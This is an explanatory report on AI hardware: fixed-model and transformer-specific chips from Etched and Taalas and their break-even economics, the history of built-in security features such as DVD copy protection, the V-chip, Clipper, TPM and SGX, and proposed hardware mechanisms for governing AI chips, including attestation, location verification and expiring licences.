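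Hybrids have since become somewhat more common. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, replaces three out of four attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines Mamba layers with attention. The Chinese company MiniMax released hybrid models in early 2025 but returned to full attention that October, citing weaker reasoning over several steps and immature software. The reasoning problem concerns the merit of the design and the software problem is part of Hooker's lottery, so this case doesn't show which matters more. The leading closed models don't show this either, because their developers rarely publish the designs.

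### Etched's retreat from transformers only

In June 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. It could load new weights and handle small changes to the model's design, but it could not run older image-recognition networks or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. If another architecture replaced transformers, the company wrote, "our chips will be useless". It expected transformers to last, partly because of the hardware lottery, since chips like Sohu would make them even harder to beat.

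Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips could process 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B, replacing 160 H100s. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, so each Sohu chip would have to do 8.75 quadrillion a second. Etched said Sohu would use over 90% of its peak speed, which implies a peak about five times the H100's in FP8. By the same calculation, the 160 H100s would be running at 22% of their peak. The claimed 20-fold advantage per chip combines about five times the peak speed with about four times the utilisation. Better software could raise the H100s' utilisation, and if it reached 60%, Sohu's advantage would fall to about sevenfold.

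Etched calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors multiply matrices, to show how much room there was for more arithmetic. But many of the other transistors provide on-chip memory and connections, which a transformer chip also needs.

Etched dropped its restriction to transformers before it delivered a chip. In June 2026, it announced working hardware that ran both Mamba and transformers such as Llama and DeepSeek (Etched, 2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, describes this as a pivot to chips that support a variety of architectures. The June announcement gave no speed in tokens per second, and the 2024 claims may not apply to the new design. The hardware may also run Mamba less efficiently than transformers.

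Etched delivered its first rack to a customer, the trading firm Jane Street, in July 2026, after what its chief executive described as three years of work. Jane Street led Etched's next funding round, so its order is less independent than an ordinary sale. Etched reports over $1 billion in signed contracts.

Kleiner Perkins, another investor, says that Etched's thesis expanded "as the market evolved". A likely reason is that chips take several years to develop, so designers have to guess what models will look like by then. Transformers themselves keep changing, and Yazdanbakhsh warned that new attention mechanisms could quickly make hardware for older transformers obsolete. A chip that supports several architectures is somewhat less efficient but reduces that risk.

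### A model fixed in the circuit

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B and cannot run another model. An ordinary chip reads the weights from memory as it generates each token, while HC1 stores them in the circuits that do the multiplying. According to Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*, Taalas claims that a single transistor can store a weight and multiply by it.

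Taalas reports that it measured over 17,000 tokens a second for one user. A rough calculation makes this plausible. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 4 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so it could generate at most about 840 tokens a second for one user.

The advantage in total output may be much smaller, because a graphics chip can serve many users at once. An H100 running at 30% of its peak BF16 speed could produce about 18,600 tokens a second in total. HC1's total output would be similar if 17,000 tokens a second is its limit for all users together. In that case, HC1 would have to compete on price and power. CNX Software (2026) reports that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as a chip from Cerebras, a maker of very fast AI hardware, and uses a tenth of the power. Futurum Group noted in August 2026 that Taalas's speed and power figures had not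 yet been independently validated.

Users can change the length of text HC1 handles and add small sets of extra weights, called low-rank adapters, to adjust the model's behaviour, but the original weights and their number format are fixed. A developer who finds a fault in the model after manufacture can correct it only with adapters or with checks outside the chip. Replacing the model requires new chips, which Taalas says it can produce in about two months, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

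Larger models would need many chips. At HC1's density, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1 would fill about 84 of them, each with different weights and therefore a different circuit. Taalas has simulated a multi-chip version of this model and claims a speed of 12,000 tokens a second per user. Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas* reported that, as of August 2026, the company's chip still ran only the small Llama model, and larger ones were in development.

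AMD agreed to buy Taalas that month and plans to combine Taalas's technology with Instinct, AMD's line of programmable AI chips (AMD, 2026). By November, AMD had completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD had not announced a product or a date.

### How long a fixed model has to stay useful

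When users abandon a model, a programmable chip can run its successor, but a fixed-model chip loses its purpose. It therefore has to recover its cost while people still want that model. The number of months this takes is

T = (D + N × c) ÷ (s × Q)

*D* is the cost of preparing the circuit for one model, *N* is the number of chips, and *c* is the cost of making each one. *Q* is monthly demand in millions of tokens, and *s* is the saving per million tokens before subtracting the cost of the chips.

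The values used here, $10 million for *D* and $1,000 for *c*, are guesses. *D* is below Hooker's range for a new chip because Taalas reuses much of its design. If each chip runs at 17,000 tokens a second for half of the time, it produces about 22 billion tokens a month. The calculation uses a saving of $0.10 per million tokens, the price Cerebras charged for this model in February 2026, and also a saving of $0.02 in case other suppliers are cheaper. It leaves out electricity, which adds very little to the cost.

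| Tokens a month | Chips needed | Time to break even at $0.02 | Time to break even at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 45 | 42 years | 8 years |
| 10 trillion | 448 | 52 months | 10 months |
| 100 trillion | 4,477 | 7 months | 1.4 months |

The chip's speed makes it harder to recover the design cost, because a few dozen chips can meet demand for a trillion tokens a month. Only a very popular model would justify the expense.

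Production time also uses up part of the model's life. If a model stays competitive for a year and the chips take two months to make, ten months remain. The case with 10 trillion tokens and a saving of $0.10 needs slightly more than that. Chips that took two years would arrive after the model was obsolete. Hooker cites a rule that hardware is viable only if its use lasts more than three years, and Taalas is betting that faster, cheaper production can shorten that period. HC1 was late if models stay competitive for only a year, since Meta had released the model it runs 19 months before Taalas announced the chip.

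The saving would probably shrink as programmable chips improved. If it fell by 5% a month, the ten-month case would take about 14 months to break even. The 52-month case would never break even, because total savings would never exceed 20 times the first month's.

AMD can bear this risk more easily than a start-up could. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* notes that, on its own, Taalas had to choose the right model, find enough customers and hope the model still mattered when the chips arrived. AMD can offer fixed chips for stable, heavily used models and sell its Instinct chips for everything else. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expected graphics chips to make up most of the market because they can support new models.

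Cars and factory robots may suit fixed models better than data centres do, because their makers often want to keep a tested model unchanged for years. In data centres, some fixed chips may still be worth running for simple tasks long after better models appear, because their owners have already paid for them and the electricity costs little. At 200 watts and $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, HC1's electricity costs about a thirtieth of a cent per million tokens. This would keep old models in use without locking anyone in, since customers could send their next request to a different chip.

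## Security features built into earlier hardware

A circuit that decodes video or multiplies matrices helps the person who buys it. A security feature may mainly help somebody else. Copy protection in a DVD player is there for the film studios, and the owner would be just as happy with a player that ignored it. Buyers have little reason to ask for such a feature, so manufacturers need some other reason to include it:

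| Feature | Purpose | Why manufacturers included it | Could it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD and HDMI copy protection | Limits the copying of films | Licence terms | Hardly |
| V-chip | Blocks television programmes by rating | US law | Not in early sets |
| Clipper chip | Encrypts calls but lets police decrypt them | Government persuasion and orders | No |
| Trusted Platform Module | Stores keys and records which software a PC starts | Microsoft's requirements | On some PCs |
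| Intel's SGX | Hides a program's data from the rest of the computer | Intel's own decision | Partly |
| GEA-1 | Encrypts mobile data | Phone standards | Yes, by software update |

### Copy protection on DVDs and HDMI cables

Film studios scramble most DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). A player needs secret keys to unscramble them, and its manufacturer gets those keys only by signing a licence, as Loeb & Loeb's *RealNetworks, Inc., et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009) explains. The licence includes rules against copying, so a company that wants to sell a DVD player has to accept limits on what the player can do.

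The film, computer and electronics industries created the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) in December 1998 to run the scheme. According to an account on a Stanford University website, they agreed to spread the costs over the hundreds of companies involved. Buyers presumably paid part of these costs through the price of a player.

In 1999 programmers published software that unscrambled DVDs without a licence. The industry could not fix CSS, the scrambling system, because discs scrambled in a new way would not have played on the millions of players people already owned. The CSS licence still remained in force. RealNetworks developed RealDVD, a program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. The company settled with the studios and DVD CCA in March 2010, and the court permanently barred it from selling the program, Loeb & Loeb reported.

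Kaleidescape, which makes home film servers, held out for longer. DVD CCA demanded in December 2003 that the company stop selling its system until it complied with the licence, and sued a year later, according to Residential Systems' *What Kaleidescape's DVD CCA Lawsuit Settlement Means to Dealers*. They settled in June 2014. Kaleidescape (2014) announced that systems sold from 30 November 2014 would no longer import protected DVDs, so customers would have to insert the disc to watch it. By then, anyone could find free software that copied DVDs, but a licensed company could not sell a product that did so. DVD CCA was still setting its membership fees in January 2026.

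High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, does a similar job on the cable between a player and a television. The two devices check that both have licensed keys and then encrypt the picture. All those keys come from one master key. Researchers warned in 2001 that outsiders could reconstruct it, and in September 2010 somebody posted it online. Intel confirmed on 16 September that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*.

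The leak ended HDCP's security in principle, since anyone could now produce valid keys. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* still predicted that the main electronics companies would keep taking licences. It called HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". TechSpot reported that Intel also expected HDCP to survive, because of its large installed base, its several hundred licensees and the American law against devices that defeat copy protection.

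The studios kept some protection even after HDCP's master key became public. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, pointed out that defeating HDCP required custom hardware, whereas software could unscramble a DVD. A pirate would have to build and sell a device, which is harder to do unnoticed than posting a program.

Intel's forecast was right. Digital Content Protection, the company that licenses HDCP, still offers keys for the original version. It raised their price in March 2024, an increase it announced alongside its *Notice of HDCP 2.x Device Key Fee Increase* (2023). Manufacturers pay these fees, and viewers sometimes find that their televisions and players don't work together.

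A newer version, HDCP 2, has stronger encryption, but it could not just replace the old one. A licence clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Device Key Fees Clause in Contracts* allows changes only if products made earlier still work with products made later. Studios could require HDCP 2 for 4K films, which older televisions could not show in full detail anyway. Requiring it for ordinary films would have cut off existing customers. If owners replace 12% of televisions a year, 28% would still lack a new feature ten years after it became standard in new sets.

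### The V-chip in American televisions

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new televisions with screens of at least 13 inches to include a parental control called the V-chip. Broadcasters send a rating with each programme, and the chip blocks programmes with ratings that a parent has marked as unacceptable. To use it, parents have to set a password and choose the ratings themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes their use of the chip as entirely optional.

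Viewers were reluctant to pay for the V-chip, according to 1998 surveys reported in National Catholic Register's *Poll Says Most Parents Look To TV Ratings for Guidance*. But the law required one in nearly all sets made after December 1999, so everyone who bought one of these sets helped pay for the technology, whether or not they wanted it or had children.

Few parents used the V-chip. In a telephone survey of 800 parents in May and June 2001, the Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) found that 40% owned a television with a V-chip. Only 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, were using it to block programmes with sexual or violent content. More than half of all parents had used TV ratings to decide what their children could watch.

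A large part of the problem was that parents didn't know whether they had a V-chip. The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips* reported that more than 80% of the parents either had no V-chip or didn't know whether they had one. That leaves fewer than 20% who knew they had one, and since 7% of parents used the chip, more than a third of that group used it. This is still a minority, but it suggests the feature was much less unwanted than the 17% figure implies.

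Older sets in the same house also made the V-chip less useful. At a replacement rate of 12% a year, about 17% of televisions would have had the chip after a year and a half. In a family with three sets, the chance that at least one had it would be about 44%, close to the 40% that Kaiser found. But a child could still watch a blocked programme on any set without the chip.

The ratings posed a different risk, because an early V-chip recognised a fixed list of ratings and could not have blocked programmes under a new system. The television industry added letters for violence, sex and coarse language to its ratings in 1997, before the chips became standard, and has kept essentially the same system since. The fixed lists were therefore never really tested, and there is no good evidence that they stopped anyone from introducing better ratings. The US communications regulator still acted on the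 risk in 2004, when it required manufacturers to design digital televisions that could adapt to changed ratings.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt calls strongly but still let the police decrypt them. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead of an ordinary cipher, and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices.

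The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how this would work:

1. The factory gives each chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each hold one part of it, an arrangement called key escrow.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agree on a temporary key for that call.
3. The chip sends its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, encrypted with its permanent key, along with the call.
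4. Police who have recorded the call and obtained a court order take the serial number to both agencies. They combine the two parts of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Using Clipper was voluntary, even for federal agencies. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 devices in this product line, and some of those used other ciphers and had no Clipper chip. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories at the time, recalls that AT&T was the only company to make a full product with Clipper, and that the product cost over $1,000.

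Customers had little reason to pay for the chip. AT&T's device turned speech into 4,800 bits, or 600 bytes, a second. Even if software encryption took 1,000 processor cycles per byte, it would have used only about 2% of the capacity of a 33-megahertz PC processor of that period. A dedicated circuit offers little advantage for such a small task. Customers also had many alternatives, with an industry survey in June 1993 counting 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

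The design also made Clipper hard to repair. Its encryption method was secret, and each chip's key was permanent. In 1994 Blaze found that the safeguards meant to guarantee police access were weak. This weakness harmed the government rather than the user, and fixing it would have required making new chips.

The key escrow policy lasted somewhat longer than the chip. In 1996 the government proposed letting private companies hold the keys, and it allowed firms to export stronger encryption if they committed to building in key recovery. It abandoned the policy around the end of 1997. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes this mainly to technology companies, led by Microsoft, which argued that foreign customers would not buy products to which the US government held a key. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow in a policy paper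 in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October.

Jarvis and Martin base their conclusion partly on interviews with about a dozen people, conducted more than twenty years after the events, and the interviewees disagreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), thought court rulings against the export controls were the main cause. Stewart Baker, once the agency's chief lawyer, credited both industry and privacy campaigners. He also suspected that key escrow could have been made acceptable abroad by letting each country hold the keys for products sold there, but said nobody examined the industry's argument closely. Lost exports may explain why the policy ended, but the chip sold poorly because it cost a lot and gave private customers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

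A related chip did better with a government buyer. The NSA asked for bids to supply 750,000 Fortezza cards, which applied the same encryption and key escrow to computer data, mainly for the Defense Department's messaging system. A single large customer can keep a security feature in production even if the public has no interest in it.

### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor in a PC. It can be a separate chip or a protected part of the main processor. Besides storing encryption keys, it records which software the computer starts. Before each program in the start-up sequence runs, the computer sends the TPM a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the program does. The TPM combines this fingerprint with the value it already holds:

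new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

If somebody tampers with any program in the sequence, the final value changes. The TPM can then withhold the key to an encrypted disk. It can also sign the value so that an outsider can check it, which is a form of attestation. The owner benefits directly from disk encryption if the laptop is stolen, though few people are likely to have chosen a PC for its TPM.

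Version 1.2 of the standard, from 2003, used a single hash function, SHA-1, for this record. Two years later, cryptographers showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended, and in 2017 a team produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The fault was in the standard as well as the chips, because version 1.2 gave software no way to select another function.

Version 2.0 of the TPM standard, released in 2014, lets a TPM support several hash functions and lets software choose one. The industry can now adopt a new function without writing a new standard, although each TPM still needs circuits or firmware to compute it. Version 2.0 uses different commands from version 1.2, so developers had to rewrite software made for the older version.

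Microsoft got PC makers to adopt TPM 2.0 by requiring it in new Windows 10 models from July 2016 and in all PCs that officially run Windows 11, released in October 2021. Some manufacturers offered firmware that converted TPM 1.2 chips to 2.0, and many owners only had to switch on a TPM already inside their processor. Other owners had no official way to upgrade. When regular support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, they had to buy a new PC, sign up for temporary extra updates or go without updates.

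The TPM requirement accounts for only part of this, because Windows 11 also rules out most processors from before about 2018, including many that have TPM 2.0. Still, Microsoft's decision moved the PC industry off an ageing hash function, which no appeal to buyers could have done, and owners of older PCs paid much of the cost.

### Intel's SGX and Ultra HD Blu-ray

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep data in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read. According to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*, SGX arrived in 2015, the same year as Ultra HD Blu-ray, a disc format for 4K films. PCs needed SGX to play these discs. The studios regarded PC owners as possible pirates, and SGX hid the decryption from them.

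Researchers found many vulnerabilities in SGX over the next few years. Intel could fix some of them with updates, but it left SGX out of its 11th-generation Core processors, which reached desktop PCs in 2021. Intel confirms on a support page that these and newer Core processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray. Older PCs may also lose the ability. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, warned that new drivers or firmware could remove SGX from machines that had it.

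CyberLink advised people who wanted to keep watching the discs to stay with a 7th- to 10th-generation processor and to consider not installing Windows 11 or the latest Intel drivers, according to *Don't upgrade your PC if you want to watch DVDs or Blu-rays*. Viewers who followed this advice might have missed security fixes in order to keep a feature that protected the studios.

What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* attributes the removal of SGX to its vulnerabilities. They can't be the whole explanation, because Intel kept SGX in its server processors. Cloud companies want enclaves on servers to assure customers that nobody else can read their data, and AI chips now have similar enclaves. PC owners had much less use for SGX. What Hi-Fi? noted that relatively few PCs had a disc drive, so Intel risked few sales by dropping SGX. People who had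 played these discs on their old PCs could still buy a separate player, but they had to pay extra for it.

### A weak cipher in mobile phones

GEA-1 encrypts data on GPRS, a mobile data system from the late 1990s, when many countries restricted exports of strong encryption. A team that included researchers from Ruhr University Bochum concluded that GEA-1's designers had deliberately made it weak, according to Vumetric's *GPRS-era mobile data encryption algorithm GEA/1 was weak by design* (2021).

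Phone standards have banned GEA-1 from new handsets since 2013, but researchers still found it in the Huawei P9 lite, from 2016, and the iPhone XR, from 2018. If every new phone since 2013 had left it out and people replaced 25% of phones a year, only 10% would still have had it by 2021. Manufacturers that kept adding GEA-1 to new phones were therefore a bigger problem than old phones still in use.

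A phone and a network agree on a cipher before they exchange data, much as a browser and a web server do. This negotiation usefully let ChaCha20 remain in use alongside AES on the web, but it also kept a weak cipher available on phones. A phone that supports stronger ciphers is still at risk if an attacker can get it to accept the weak one, so adding a strong cipher doesn't solve the problem until the weak one is removed.

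Manufacturers had little incentive to remove the GEA-1 cipher. Keeping it costs almost nothing, while removing it takes engineering time and might cause problems with older networks. The phone's owner bears the risk but has no practical way of knowing the cipher is there.

Removing GEA-1 was technically easy once people paid attention. The researchers told manufacturers about the weakness before publishing it, so that the manufacturers could remove the cipher through software updates. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2021), ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had also decided that future phones should not support the related cipher GEA-2.

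### Features nobody keeps and features nobody removes

A manufacturer will usually include a security feature if leaving it out would cost more than putting it in, almost regardless of whether the protection still works. Suppose, using invented prices, that a feature costs $1 per device. A $50 DVD player without CSS could not legally play most films, so it would lose almost every sale. But if only one buyer in a thousand rejected a $300 processor because it lacked SGX, leaving SGX out would save $1 per processor and lose an average of 30 cents in revenue. This difference shows why CSS lasted and SGX did not.

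A security feature that buyers don't want can disappear once the company behind it loses interest, even if someone else still depends on it, as happened with SGX on PCs. Clipper never got far enough for anyone to depend on it. A feature tied to something buyers do want, such as films or a working phone connection, can remain long after its protection has failed. The V-chip had neither problem, because the law kept it in televisions and it worked, but most parents never turned it on.

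An update can remove a weak security feature, such as the GEA-1 cipher in a phone, but it can also remove one that the owner still needs, such as SGX in a PC. Permanent circuits prevent both removal and repair, so nobody could take out or fix Clipper's key escrow after the chip was sold.

Compatibility promises make broken features especially hard to remove. HDCP's licence preserves old versions for a good reason, to keep people's televisions working, but this also keeps a broken version in use. Microsoft instead dropped support for some working PCs with Windows 11, an outcome similar to the excess momentum that Farrell and Saloner described.

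A deadline for changing hardware works only if somebody enforces it. PCs without TPM 2.0 could not officially run Windows 11, so both manufacturers and owners noticed the requirement. Phones that still contained the weak cipher GEA-1 after the 2013 deadline worked normally, and their makers faced no obvious penalty. Standards bodies usually test whether a phone has the required features. To retire a weak cipher, they also have to test that the phone will not use it.

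## Safety features in AI chips

Some AI chips already have security features that a government could use to enforce rules about AI. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's use. A software update can sometimes add such a mechanism by using security circuits that the chip already has (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

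The main mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | What it does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Proves a chip's identity and firmware | On sale |
| Confidential computing | Hides a customer's data from the server's operator | On sale |
| Location verification by signal delay | Shows that a chip is within some distance of a known server | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 |
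| Expiring licences | Stop or slow a chip when its permission runs out | Design |
| Limits on connected chips | Prevent unapproved large clusters | Design |
| Flexible guarantees (flexHEG) | Enforce rules that can change after sale | Design |
| Embedded off-switch | Repeats the licence check all over the chip | Design |

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation lets an outsider check which chip is answering and which firmware it runs. On Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, it works roughly as follows:

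1. During manufacture, each chip gets its own secret key, and Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it records fingerprints of its firmware, much as a TPM does for the software on a PC.
3. The outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The outsider checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware.

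Nvidia runs an online service for the last step and keeps a reference list for each firmware version, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*.

Confidential computing builds on attestation. Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre. Its software runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, similar to an SGX enclave. The software first checks the AI chip's attestation and agrees on an encryption key with the chip. It then sends the encrypted records, which only the chip can decrypt. The server's owner can switch it off but can't read the data.

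A valid attestation from an Nvidia chip shows that the chip is genuine and running approved firmware. It does not show where the chip is, who is using it or what it is calculating. Checking the calculation requires other methods, such as repeating part of it on another chip. Anyone relying on the attestation also has to trust Nvidia, which issues the certificates and decides which firmware to approve.

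### Working out where a chip is

US export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers usually evade the rules by routing chips through a third country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally, for example into Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them on to China.

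Attestation makes it possible to check afterwards whether a chip is still where it should be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* has an upper limit:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Dividing by two accounts for the journey there and back. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in empty space, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so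 the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its answer. An inspector shouldn't subtract an assumed signing time unless it is certain that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

A slow answer proves little about where a chip is. A chip in Bangkok, about 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, might take 28 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. This shows only that the chip is within 2,800 kilometres of Singapore, a range that includes Hainan. A landmark server in Bangkok would solve the problem, since the chip could answer it within a few milliseconds. The method therefore needs servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

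A chip's owner can delay its reply to the server but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel, so a chip in China can't pass for one in Singapore. GPS is more precise but easier to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The main way to cheat the timing check would be to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. The timing needs only software, but the check also depends on how well the chip's circuits protect the key.

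Cost should not be an obstacle. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that such a system was the cheapest available method, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

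Checking a chip's location by signal delay has two large gaps. First, a boxed chip can't respond to signals, so the method is of little use during shipping and storage, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges. The paper suggests using signal delay as a first check, and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. Second, the method doesn't address remote use, since a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia. The US Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote use in November 2026.

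### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers collects data about each chip, including its location, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The software was mainly meant to help data centres find faults and idle chips. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it could not disable a chip and was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

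Declining has since become harder. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the programme to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that they could show government auditors which chips they had and where.

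The programme covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many as a leading AI company might use to train one model, based on O'Gara and colleagues' figure for 2024. Nvidia had not announced when the requirement would start or how exactly it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software also runs on the older Hopper chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips get the cryptographic check of identity and configuration. Without that check, an auditor has to rely more on the customer not to falsify its servers' reports.

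### Expiring licences

Location checks tell the authorities that a chip is missing, but the chip continues to work. An expiring licence would change that. O’Gara and colleagues call the idea offline licensing, because the chip doesn't need a constant connection to the issuer. A typical design would work like this:

1. The chip creates a request that contains its identity and a new random number.
2. The owner sends the request to the issuer, which could be the chip's maker or a government agency.
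3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that chip, that random number and a fixed amount of use.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its circuits and begins counting down.
5. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

A licence could cover a set number of days or a set number of operations. An H100 running at its peak BF16 speed does about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. A licence for that many operations would last 100 days if the chip ran at 30% of its peak speed. Counting operations avoids the need for a clock that the owner can't tamper with.

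A short licence limits how long a smuggled chip stays useful, but makes legitimate owners more dependent on the issuer. A chip that disappears the day after renewal works for another 29 days under a 30-day licence. A one-day licence would cut this to hours, but a two-day failure at the issuer could then shut down every data centre that relies on its licences.

### Off-switches, cluster limits and flexible guarantees

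If the licence check is in one place on the chip, an attacker with laboratory equipment might bypass it. James Petrie has proposed an embedded off-switch with thousands of small, independent checking circuits spread throughout the chip. Each would create its own random number and block essential operations until it received a valid licence. If disabling one circuit took an hour, disabling a thousand on a single chip would take about six weeks. But having many circuits would not protect against theft of the issuer's signing key or a design mistake that all the circuits share.

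O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can work together. Training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips. If chips encrypted these connections and accepted data only from chips on an approved list, the list could cap the size of a cluster. Owners could still run and train smaller models without permission. However, data centres connect their chips in many different ways, so a limit that suits one layout might obstruct legitimate work in another.

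Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design by Petrie and others. It adds a separate processor that monitors the AI chip's activity and can block it. A protective enclosure around both would detect or resist attempts to open it. The processor enforces rules written in software, which authorised parties can update. One rule might report how much computation a training run used, and another might stop a run that exceeded an agreed limit. The processor could confirm that the owner obeyed a rule without revealing the model or the data.

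All of these designs depend on the chip resisting tampering by someone who has it for years and may have a government's resources. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Location checks are more developed, partly because they require less of the hardware.

### How soon most chips could have a new feature

How long it takes to add a safety feature depends on which part of the product has to change. One practitioner, drawing partly on conversations with semiconductor companies, estimates that firmware changes would take a few weeks to two months. Adding a small controller to the circuit board could take a few months, though other board changes depend on scarce parts such as memory. Changing the chip itself would take more than two years.

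Hooker gives a similar figure of two to three years for a new chip. Google's first AI chip took less time but was much simpler than current ones. Fleet Intelligence took five months from announcement to general release, so the firmware estimate may be optimistic for a complete service.

New chips then have to replace or outnumber the old ones. If owners retire a share *r* of the old capacity each year and total capacity grows by a share *g*, the share of capacity with the feature *t* years after the first sales is

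1 − ((1 − r) ÷ (1 + g))^t

This is the formula for video decoders with growth added. The table assumes that owners retire 15% of old capacity a year and that every new chip has the feature. It counts the years from the decision to add the feature, allowing six months for a board change and two and a half years for a chip change:

| Change | Half of capacity, if total doubles yearly | Half of capacity, if total grows 20% a year |
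|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Chip | 3.3 years | 4.5 years |

A company that decided at the start of 2027 to put a new circuit in its chips would first sell them in mid-2029. Half of all capacity would have the circuit by spring 2030 if capacity kept growing fast, or by early to mid-2031 if growth slowed. If some chip makers left the circuit out, so that only 70% of new capacity had it, reaching half would take about four years instead of 3.3 in the fast-growth case. Firmware updates are quicker because they can add features to chips that customers already own, provided the chips have the necessary security circuits and the owners install the update.

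The share of capacity can be misleading, though. In the fast case, after two years of sales, chips without the feature would make up only 18% of capacity, but 72% of the original ones would still be running. These old chips matter less for verifying how companies train the largest new models, since those companies mostly use new chips. They remain a problem for preventing smuggling, and smugglers would have a reason to seek them out.

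### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The original Senate text would have required covered chips to have location verification mechanisms within 180 days. In July, the House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and accepted inspections as an alternative. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office.

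Huizenga, a Republican congressman, offered a longer version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. Any of these could qualify:

- regular inspections or stocktaking at the approved site;
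- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- signal-delay checks through a landmark server;
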